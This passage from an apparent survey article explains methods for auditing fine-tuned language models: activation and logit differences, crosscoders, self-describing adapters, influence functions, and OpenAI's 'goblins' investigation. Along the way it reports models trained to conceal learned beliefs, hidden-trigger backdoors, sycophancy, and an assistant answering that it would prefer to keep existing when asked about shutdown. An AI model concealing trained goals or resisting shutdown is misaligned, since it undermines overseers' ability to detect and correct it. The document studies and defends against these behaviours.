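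For a test that doesn't require knowing the answer in advance, the researchers gave the tokens and the steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent could also ask both models a limited number of questions before describing the training goal. A second agent could chat with the models and see their ordinary answers to the same 20 requests, but not the tokens or steered answers. A separate language model graded each description from 1 to 5.

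| Information for the agent | Questions allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 means the agent found the broad goal. For the false facts, it had to name only the topic, such as cake baking. A higher grade required specific claims, such as an oven temperature of 450 degrees. So the agent given the differences could nearly always tell roughly what a model had been trained on, but usually missed most of the details.

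Minder and colleagues describe the agent as over 30 times better at identifying details, which is the ratio of 30% to 1%. One model out of 33 would be 3%, so the 1% presumably counts runs, of which there were five per model. In that case, the ratio depends on one or two lucky runs and could easily have been 15 or 60. The gap between 91% and 39% is more reliable, and it would have been larger without the guessing-game models, because chatting with them is enough to reveal the game.

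The advantage doesn't seem to depend on the choice of agent or grader. The researchers repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and two other models as graders, and a statistical analysis showed no clear difference between them. Access to the activation differences raised the grades most, and asking more questions also helped.

In a harder test, the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the model from before any assistant training. The difference then included everything the model had learned about being an assistant, as well as the false fact. The agent still did about as well across five false facts in two models. Narrow training that comes last can evidently dominate the average difference even when it follows much broader training.

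### Why narrow training leaves a constant shift

The shift could be a harmless by-product of training, or the model could be using it. To find out, Minder and colleagues removed it while the fine-tuned model was running:

h(new) = h(tuned) − uuᵀ( h(tuned) − h(original) )

where u is the average difference scaled to a length of 1. This is activation patching restricted to one direction. Along u, the activations return to the original model's values, and in every other direction they stay as they were.

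They removed the shift from three small models that had learned false facts. The loss on the training documents rose in all three, so the shift had been helping the models predict those documents. The loss on ordinary text fell in a Qwen model and a Llama model, so the shift had been making their predictions there worse. In Gemma-3-1B, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly.

The rise in Gemma's loss is probably weak evidence about the shift itself. The loss rose by a similar amount when the researchers replaced activations along directions unrelated to the training, which they computed as the difference between the original model's activations at two random positions in chat data. Fine-tuning had apparently changed so much of Gemma that mixing in the original's activations disrupted it whichever direction they chose.

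These results are consistent with overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training data. If every training document is about cakes, constantly pushing the activations towards cakes lowers the loss on every document. The push makes predictions about other subjects worse, but the model never trains on other subjects, so nothing counteracts it. The gradient-overlap formula predicts this constant shift when texts share a large common component.

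The experiment doesn't show that the shift holds everything the model learned. A permanent shift towards cakes might make the word "oven" more likely, but it can't by itself supply the right temperature. This may be one reason the agent found topics so much more easily than details.

### Mixed data and ordinary chat training

If the shift survives because nothing in training penalises it, adding unrelated text should make it smaller. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. Adding 4,000 samples weakened the shift considerably. When there was as much web text as false-fact text, no agent averaged a grade above 2.

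The unrelated text sometimes also weakened what the model learned. In Llama-3.2-1B, the trace disappeared after the researchers added 4,000 samples, but the model's answers also showed less belief in the false facts. This drop in belief was much smaller in Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-1B. Training on fewer documents likewise weakened both the trace and the beliefs.

Mixing can therefore hide a change without undoing it. The clearest case comes from models that the researchers retrained on harmful advice, some with ordinary conversations mixed in. The conversations weakened the trace, although the agent could still do better with it than by asking 50 questions, but they reduced the misalignment only slightly, if at all. The topic of the advice (finance, medicine or sports) affected the misalignment much more.

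This is probably because mixed training rewards a model for changing its behaviour only where the change helps. A model trained on both cakes and weather reports does best if it changes what it writes about cakes but not what it writes about the weather. Averaging over unrelated text therefore mostly misses the change, so the lack of a visible trace is poor evidence that a model has learned nothing unusual.

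The standard training that turns a language model into an assistant leaves little or no trace of this kind. When Minder and colleagues compared three models before and after this training, the differences mostly revealed no more than the activations of either version alone. The one exception was seven Chinese phrases in Qwen3-1.7B, such as "under the circumstance", and it is unclear whether they were related to the training. The researchers didn't have the companies' data, so they judged relevance using a public dataset instead.

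Models adapted to a broad field fall between these extremes. The researchers tested three versions of a small Qwen model that can process images, which others had fine-tuned on biomedical, food or satellite pictures. The trace was faint, but it helped the agent more than asking 50 questions did. The agent did worse when it could ask five questions as well as use the trace. It often had the right idea at first, then lost it while describing imaginary pictures to the model, because it couldn't send real ones.

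Whether the method would find a preference for owls depends on how the model acquired it. Someone who takes a public model and trains it only on questions about favourite animals will probably leave a clear trace, even if the model had already had a lot of varied training. Changing all the weights instead of using LoRA wouldn't hide the trace, since full fine-tuning left slightly stronger ones. But if the preference came from a few hundred examples among a million ordinary conversations, the average difference would mostly reflect the other conversations.

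This is also a problem for researchers who test their tools on narrowly trained models. Minder and colleagues warn that a tool can pass such a test because the models are unrealistically easy. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible, as long as the model still learns what it is supposed to.

### Comparing logits instead

In further tests by Minder and colleagues, the relevant tokens became clearer in later layers and were clearest in the last one. This suggests comparing the models' logits directly. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, did this, with Minder and Dumas among the authors. At each position in a set of unrelated texts, they calculate how much fine-tuning changed the logit of every token:

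Δ(v) = z(tuned; v) − z(original; v)

At each position, they list the 100 tokens that rose most, then count how often each token appears across all the lists. Their suggested settings of 1,000 texts and 30 positions per text produce 30,000 lists.

The method can detect changes far too small to show in what the model writes. Suppose "owl" has a probability of one in a million at some point in a weather report, and fine-tuning raises its logit by 0.3. Its probability rises to 1.35 in a million, a difference that no reasonable number of sampled reports would reveal. But if fewer than 100 other tokens have larger logit increases, "owl" is still on the list of the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. If this happens in most texts, "owl" ends up near the top of the count.

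Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on models trained on false facts mixed with different amounts of web text. Their method found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent with access to those tokens got better grades. The advantage held even with twice as much web text as false-fact text, a ratio at which the older method largely fails.

They also tried a more realistic target, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had built for auditing exercises. It had learned 52 false claims about reward models, the models that score answers in reinforcement learning. One was that reward models give recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate. It was then trained to conceal what it had learned. The tokens that rose most often included "AI", "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in another claim. In total, the tokens related to at least a third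 of the 52 claims.

This figure is somewhat high because the researchers matched the tokens against a list of claims they already had. "Kotlin" is unlikely to have matched by chance, but they also counted "math" and "Tech", which would fit something on almost any list of 52 subjects. An auditor without the list who saw "chocolate" would still have to work out that the claim was about recipes and scores.

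The choice of unrelated text also matters. One of the claims was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word. Colour-related tokens appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. An auditor may therefore miss a preference that depends on context unless they include the right kind of text.

Training on several subjects at once mixes their tokens together. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues used a standard method for finding topics in documents, which groups tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same places. They tried it on a model that had learned false facts about cakes and about comments in Python code. One group of tokens was about baking and another was mostly about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments of words in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents, which showed that the logits reflected the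 format of the training data as well as its subject.

Logit-difference amplification uses the same differences to change what the model writes. The idea is to exaggerate whatever fine-tuning did:

z(amplified) = z(tuned) + α( z(tuned) − z(original) )

Suppose fine-tuning raises the owl's logit by 2, which increases its probability from 0.1% to 0.7%. This preference is too weak to notice. With α at 3, the logit rises by another 6, and the model answers "owl" about 75% of the time. Someone who asks a few questions would notice this, even if they weren't looking for a preference for owls.

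In practice, fine-tuning changes thousands of logits slightly, and amplification exaggerates all of these changes. Kocher and colleagues point out that an answer that starts out very unlikely may need so much amplification that the text becomes incoherent before the answer appears. Counting tokens on fixed text avoids this, because the model doesn't have to write anything. But amplification can show a whole behaviour in context, while counting produces only a list of words.

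### Crosscoders and other ways to find the changed parts

Average differences and token counts work best for changes that affect most texts. Crosscoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, can in principle find changes that affect only a few. A crosscoder describes the activations of both models with one shared dictionary of features:

h(original) ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(original)

h(tuned) ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(tuned)

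fᵢ is how active feature i is at the current token, and the two vectors dᵢ are what the feature contributes in each model. Training makes both approximations as accurate as possible, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive at any one token. If a feature's vector is long in the fine-tuned model and close to zero in the original, fine-tuning may have added that feature. A researcher can then look at the texts where it is active. In the owl example, such a feature might respond to questions about favourites.

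However, some of these apparent differences come from the way the crosscoder learns. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the penalty counts a shared feature twice, once for each model, but the feature also improves the approximation for both. Which features look exclusive to one model therefore depends partly on how training balances these effects. The review also notes that the two models often have nearly the same number of exclusive features, which would be an odd coincidence if these features were simply what fine-tuning had added.

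*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) has since presented a version of the method meant for narrow fine-tuning. Crosscoders may also suit broad training better than average differences do. Minder and others had earlier used them to study the training that turns a language model into an assistant, and found several interesting signals.

Another problem is that a feature in the fine-tuned model may come from the text used for the comparison rather than the fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also a review, describes a way to separate the two. Researchers first learn a dictionary of features on the original model, then continue training the dictionary in stages, introducing the fine-tuning data and the fine-tuned model separately before combining them. A feature that changes only when the model changes is more likely to reflect what the model learned.

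Researchers can also start from the weight update. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a method called Watch the Weights, which uses the singular value decomposition from earlier to find the strongest directions in each layer's update. It then flags any prompt whose activations point unusually strongly along one of these directions. On models with hidden triggers, it flagged up to 100% of the triggered requests and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones.

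A monitor like this can't catch anything until someone uses the trigger, while the methods of Minder and colleagues work on unrelated text. But they tested their methods on narrow fine-tunes, not on models with triggers, so we can't tell from the published results which approach is better.

### Training a model to describe its own update

The methods so far produce tokens, features or strange answers that someone still has to interpret. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe their own weight updates in words, a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning.

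They start by making thousands of fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a known topic. They then train a single LoRA adapter, A, to make all these versions name their topics when asked. The training minimises

loss(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p( yᵢ | q; θ + Δᵢ + A )

where θ stands for the original weights, Δᵢ for the update that produced version i, yᵢ for its topic and q for the question "What topic were you trained on?" Only A changes during this training. If it works on enough different updates, it should also work on an update it has never encountered.

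The first experiment is similar to the owl example. Each model had learned to act like a fan of some topic, such as Lady Gaga or quantum mechanics, and to mention it in its answers, but only when the message began with a secret code. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 of these models and kept 100 for testing. A language model scored each guess from 1 to 5 for how similar it was to the real topic, and the table shows the average scores.

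| Model | 20 ordinary questions | 20 questions with the code | Diff Interpretation Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.12 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.38 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.82 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.46 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.55 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

On the larger models, the adapter did about as well without the code as a tester who knew it. An AI agent that could question both the original and the fine-tuned model did even worse than asking the 20 ordinary questions. Raising the agent's limit from 20 messages to 100 hardly helped.

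The method needs many training models. On Qwen3-4B, the average score rose from 2.32 with 36 training models to 3.78 with 145 and 4.73 with 1,165. Each Qwen3-4B training model costs only about 1.6 cents in computing time, so all 4,760 cost about $77, not counting the text they were trained on.

The adapter also worked on some kinds of update it hadn't trained on. Scores on Qwen3-4B stayed above 4.5 when an invisible character replaced the code, and when the updates had a LoRA rank of up to 64 instead of 1. With full fine-tuning, the score was 4.58 on Gemma-3-4B but only 2.75 on Qwen3-4B. Asking the fully fine-tuned Qwen models 20 questions with the code scored 4.53, so they had learned their topics and the adapter must have failed to read them.

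In a second experiment, each model was trained on 100 invented news stories about the same event, and a new adapter had to supply the headline. The adapter scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma-3-4B. Asking the model to write a news story and having another model summarise it was simpler and did nearly as well, scoring 3.65 and 4.11. However, this method used the exact request from training, which an outsider wouldn't know.

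Even good descriptions can get important details wrong. One headline reported that officials had moved money from libraries to road repairs, but the adapter described officials delaying road repairs because the money had gone elsewhere. Someone relying on that description would have learned that the training concerned local budgets and roads, but would have wrongly believed that road repairs had lost money.

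The method failed in two other tests. An adapter trained on models that had been trained as fans of a topic scored 1.25 or less on the news models, and an adapter trained on the news models scored 1.22 or less on the fan models, where 1 is the lowest possible score. Simply asking the model gives about the same scores. Each adapter had therefore learned to detect only one kind of change, and might well miss a preference that came from an unfamiliar kind of training.

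Goel and colleagues also failed to recover the secret codes. They trained an adapter to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, and it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of the five models. They suggest that codes are harder to recover because a model only has to recognise its code, not produce it. Similarly, a program can check a password without containing it in readable form, even though anyone reading the program can see what it does when the password is correct. The researchers say this may not be the whole explanation, but the failure means that an auditor could learn that a model favours owls without learning when the model will show that preference.

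These scores also don't measure how often the method gives false positives. Every test model had a hidden topic, and the adapter had learned to always name one, so it might invent one for a model that has none. It is also unclear what the adapter responds to. It may detect the changed weights through their effect on the activations, which would make it similar to Minder and colleagues' method, but with a learned translation into words.

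*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) translates activation differences into words. A natural language autoencoder learns to describe an activation vector in text from which the vector can be reconstructed, so training it doesn't require thousands of fine-tuned models with known topics. The autoencoder identified the secret word in most cases when given the activation differences between a guessing-game model and its original. The word often appeared in descriptions of the differences at tokens that refer to the assistant. The activations there are the same for every prompt, so an auditor could read the word before the model had answered any questions.

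## Can a preference be traced to the data that taught it?

Minder and colleagues could tell that a model preferred cats, but they could not tell that it had learned this from lists of numbers. Someone who has the training data as well as the model can look for the examples responsible. The influence of a training example on an answer is how much the answer would change if the developer trained the same model without that example. If a model names the owl 28% of the time, and would have done so 27.9% of the time without one example, that example's influence is 0.1 percentage points.

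Directly measuring how each training example affects a preference takes a complete training run per example. Even then, the random order of the data can easily change the result more than a single example does.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions, which deep learning researchers borrowed from statistics, estimate the effect from the finished model. In the form used by Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, the influence of a training example z on some quantity f is

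influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here f could be the logit for "owl" after a question about favourite animals, and ∇f lists how fast f changes as each weight increases. ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z. The Hessian, H, is a table of how fast the loss gradient for each weight changes as each weight increases, averaged over the training data. Dividing the influence by the number of training examples estimates the effect of adding a second copy of z, and reversing the sign of the result estimates the effect of removing z.

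Without H⁻¹, the formula would be the gradient overlap from earlier, which describes a single training step. The Hessian accounts for the rest of the data, so an example has its largest lasting effect on weights that can change without raising the loss on other examples much. Suppose an example's gradient is the same size for two weights. Changing the first quickly raises the loss on other examples (a curvature of 10), while changing the second barely raises it (a curvature of 0.1). After retraining, the second weight will have moved 100 times as far as the first.

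For a model with eight billion weights, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues treated the layers as independent and approximated each layer's part of H with two much smaller matrices. This let them study models with up to 52 billion weights, up from the previous record of 300 million. They still needed a gradient for every training text they examined, so they searched only a fraction of the training data and included only the feed-forward weights.

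The formula also assumes that training has reached a unique best set of weights. Large models usually have many equally good sets, and developers stop training before reaching any of them, so H may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues replaced H with a better-behaved matrix and added a constant λ to its diagonal. This slightly changes what the formula estimates. It now estimates how the finished model would change if someone nudged it towards z while penalising changes to its weights and its other outputs. It will probably miss examples that mattered because, early in training, they changed how the model represented everything that came later.

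In one test, an AI assistant was asked whether it consented to being shut down, and it answered that it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". For a model with 810 million weights, the training texts that most influenced this answer merely shared words with it. One was about Anglican churches that had grown used to "existing under their own authority". For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential texts included a science-fiction scene in which a crew says goodbye to a computer named Hal, and a story about a man close to dying of thirst.

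This suggests that the larger model drew on stories about wanting to survive, but the evidence is indirect. The answer came from a fine-tuned assistant, while the researchers calculated influence on models that hadn't been fine-tuned, so they couldn't see anything fine-tuning contributed. They also found that influence was generally spread over many texts, so the Hal scene wasn't the source of the preference in any strong sense, even though it ranked highest.

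For preferences that come from DPO, the relevant example is a pair of answers. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a version without the Hessian, which, apart from constants, is

influence of a pair = (1 − σ(Δ)) × (g(chosen) − g(rejected)) · v

where each g is the gradient of an answer's log-probability, v is a weighted average of the same difference over a set of test pairs, and Δ is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. If both answers praise owls, their gradients largely cancel and the pair teaches the model little about owls. The first factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns the pair, so the same pair can look influential early in training and irrelevant at the end.

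### Checking the estimates by retraining

These estimates have a mixed record on language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this both to the approximations and to the definition of influence itself, because a change in the weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in behaviour.

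Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a stricter test. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models on the same text without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or mentioned both names in a fact. If only the model with the full data learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences must have taught it, and a good tracing method should rank them highest.

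On average, the methods scored these sentences above others, but the ten top-ranked sentences for each question were less reliable. With the largest training set, up to 86% of them were correct for the pattern in "There are few cars", but at most 30% were correct for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", which an ordinary keyword search found every time. For facts, the best result was 35%.

Some of the apparent errors may be real influences. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn when to write "himself". Among the top sentences for facts from Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one of the two names. By the paper's figures, the full Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts that its training data supported, and the filtered model lacked only 261 of these. The filter probably missed some sentences, but the model seems to have inferred many facts from text that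 never stated them.

Tracing a preference is harder still in reinforcement learning, because the training examples are answers that the model writes during training. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause. A small Qwen model first learned from ten examples to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Then, early in reinforcement learning, it received a bonus for some answers that contained "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without the answers that had received the bonus made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common on test prompts. Removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

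The gradient methods didn't reliably find this cause. They picked out the right training steps at more than four times the chance rate, but ranking the steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, did about as well. The methods were even less reliable at telling individual answers apart. In one training run, the main method scored 0.624, where 0.5 is chance. When Nautiyal had the same model write a new set of answers, the score fell to 0.526, too close to chance to count as a success.

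### Fine-tuning on one example

A simpler approach is to train the model on one example and see what changes. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, measured

effect of z on q = loss on q after training on z − loss on q before

so a negative number means that training on z made q more likely. This needs no Hessian and no access to the weights beyond the ability to fine-tune. It measures the effect of adding an example to a finished model, whereas the original definition concerns removing one and retraining.

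The researchers applied it to Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion weights, using invented words so that the model couldn't have learned the facts beforehand. After training on "a klarbu is a pimjon" and "all pimjons have a greev", the model was hardly more likely to write "a klarbu has a greev". After training separately on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", it was equally likely to write that A is bigger than C and that C is bigger than A. The model did much better when they put the same statements in the prompt instead.

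Almost every sentence also changed the loss on almost every other. Relevant sentences didn't have reliably larger effects than irrelevant ones, and the particular invented words often mattered more than the meaning.

The experiment used one small model and took a single, very small training step per example, which is too little to support Matelsky and colleagues' conclusion that popular models can't generalise or reason in the way they appear to. A model may need many examples, or many passes over them, before it connects two facts. But the density of the effects does make a preference hard to trace. If training on a sentence about hibernating frogs can shift the loss on an unrelated sentence about invented words, a small shift in the owl logit is weak evidence that an example taught the model to like owls.

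The test is also misleading once a model has fully learned the preference, because another training step on the examples that taught it changes almost nothing. Starting from the original model could avoid this. Each test takes about a second, which is practical for a few thousand fine-tuning examples but not for the millions behind a commercial assistant.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented attempt to trace an unexpected habit in a commercial model is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The investigation didn't use influence functions. A habit of using certain words isn't quite a stated preference, but it poses the same problem because nobody had set out to teach it.

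After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar with them, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Its prompt included instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

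The prompt alone might have explained that, but mentions of goblins had increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. One reward, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

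OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit had spread, it tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training with and without the prompt. They increased by nearly the same proportion. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5, the next model, found many more examples containing goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

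OpenAI's explanation for these measurements is an inference. It believes that rewarding mentions of goblins in the Nerdy style made them more common everywhere, and that the company then reinforced the habit by training on some of the model's own goblin-filled answers. This is plausible, since training on one prompt usually changes answers to others. But another reward that favoured whimsical writing in general, for example, could also have made goblins more common both in the Nerdy style and elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward, which would have distinguished between these explanations. Finding goblins in the SFT data also doesn't show how much those examples contributed to the increase.

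The spread was also uneven among ChatGPT's users. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* reproduces an OpenAI chart of the change in goblin references between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They increased by 3,881% for the Nerdy style, 737% for Quirky and 453% for Cynical, but changed little or fell slightly for Professional and Efficient. Equal proportional growth in training evidently didn't lead to equal growth in every style. A prompt that asks for a professional tone may suppress the habit, or the habit may have spread mainly to styles that resemble Nerdy.

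OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to keep them out. GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins without the Nerdy prompt support the view that the habit had spread beyond that personality, but they don't show which part of the training carried it into the new model.

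The reward also can't explain why the model first used the word "goblin", because it could only reinforce a word the model already used occasionally. OpenAI says the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1.

### Reading preference data before training

If someone had compared the high-scoring and low-scoring answers before training, they might have noticed the goblins. Researchers have developed ways to do this for human preference data without deciding in advance what to look for.

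Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, studied seven datasets in which people had chosen between two answers. They turned each answer into a vector with a text encoder and subtracted one vector from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. Like a crosscoder, this describes each vector with a few features from a learned dictionary, here about four out of 32. A language model put each feature into words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, they estimated how each feature affected people's choices:

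P(first answer wins) = σ( α + βz + γℓ )

where z is how much more strongly the first answer shows the feature, ℓ is the difference in length, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. Including ℓ keeps a general liking for long answers from passing as a liking for, say, headings.

The 32 features predicted choices fairly well, scoring 0.672 on average on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model, which can use anything in the text, scored 0.766. The features must therefore miss some details that help predict choices, and a rare preference could easily be among them.

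Different groups of people preferred different kinds of answers. Jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and in LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, but less likely in a dataset from Anthropic. In LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often because the other answer had complied with a harmful request.

In the Community Alignment dataset, raters were 34 points less likely to choose answers that emphasised sustainability. Most of the raters were politically centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest they disliked sustainability advice because it had nothing to do with the question. A model trained on their choices could still learn to avoid the subject where it matters. If it did, the data would have taught it a preference the raters didn't hold.

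To test whether the LMArena feature affected training, Movva and colleagues reversed the human choice in the 1,000 pairs that showed the feature most strongly. A reward model trained on the corrected data picked the best answer to safety questions 46.2% of the time, up from 8.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. Its other scores hardly changed. This is good evidence that a limited set of pairs caused the low safety score, though this was a reward model, not an assistant that people talk to.

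Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, took the next step and checked their predictions on an assistant. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the SFT part of Dolci, an open dataset, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations. They then grouped related features and similar pairs from Dolci's DPO data. For each group of pairs, they calculated

score = average of u inside the group − average of u in all other pairs

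where u is positive if a set of features appears more in the chosen answers and negative if it appears more in the rejected ones. Subtracting the second average removes differences found throughout the dataset, such as the greater length of chosen answers.

After running DPO, the researchers compared the model's new answers with its old ones. The predicted and observed changes in features had an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. A version of the method that looked for changes on particular kinds of prompt reached 0.58, partly because some of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so these figures don't measure how well the method predicts side effects on unfamiliar questions.

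The researchers found several problems during the inspection and then confirmed them in the trained model. Some pairs rewarded complying with unsafe requests, and the model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO than before. Others taught it to flatter people with speculative theories about physics, or to invent links to support services.

In a separate experiment, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits by rewriting the answers to 5% of the prompts in both the SFT and DPO data. One trait was mentioning goblins, which the trained model did in about half of its answers on a set of standard tests. Leaving out the affected tokens during DPO was less effective against broad traits such as cheerfulness, which have no telltale words. OpenAI's filter for creature words therefore suited goblins, but filtering by word would probably do less against a general taste for whimsy.

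### Why one source is hard to name

A preference can come from many examples that each contribute almost nothing. Suppose 10,000 examples each raise the owl logit by 0.0002. Together they raise it by 2, which takes the owl's share from 5% to 28%. Removing any one of them would lower that share by only 0.004 percentage points, which no retraining experiment could detect. If half the examples would have been enough to teach the preference, removing thousands of them might have little effect.

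Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may be hard to trace to particular training pairs. One attribution method ranks DPO pairs using the difference in activations between the models before and after DPO. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs eliminated 63% of another unwanted behaviour. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), removing 60,000 pairs didn't reduce sycophancy at all. The researchers conclude that its source is diffuse, although the method could also have ranked the wrong pairs highly.

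The raters may not have wanted sycophancy either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were, on average, only somewhat more validating than the rejected ones. The largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A model could learn to agree from those pairs and then also agree when the user is wrong. If so, no individual pair would look like a mistake.

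A preference is harder to trace when a model is trained on another model's outputs. Suppose a developer rewards a model for mentioning goblins, then trains the next model on its answers. The new model learns to mention goblins directly from the SFT data, but the data contains them because of the earlier reward. Removing the reward at that point wouldn't remove the goblins from the data. A text search can find goblins, but an inspector reading the number sequences used to train the cat-loving model would have found nothing about cats.

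Most assistants go through several stages of training, so inspecting the data from one stage can miss what another contributed. Bhalla and colleagues found that Dolci's DPO data encouraged fan fiction about questionable subjects. They removed the matching examples, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. They suggest that SFT had established the tendency and that other, related examples in the DPO data were enough to amplify it.

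Outsiders often lack the data they need to inspect reinforcement learning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scores training data from several stages for sycophancy, but couldn't score the reinforcement learning stage because developers had released only the prompts and rewards, not the model's answers.

Even with complete records, the increase in a preference can't always be divided neatly among the training stages. Suppose SFT raises the owl's share from 0.1% to 5%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 28%. Without reinforcement learning, the share would be 23 points lower. Without SFT, the model would almost never have written "owl", so reinforcement learning would have had almost no such answers to reward, and the share would have stayed near 0.1%, about 28 points lower. The two effects add up to about 51 points, although the share grew by only about 28.
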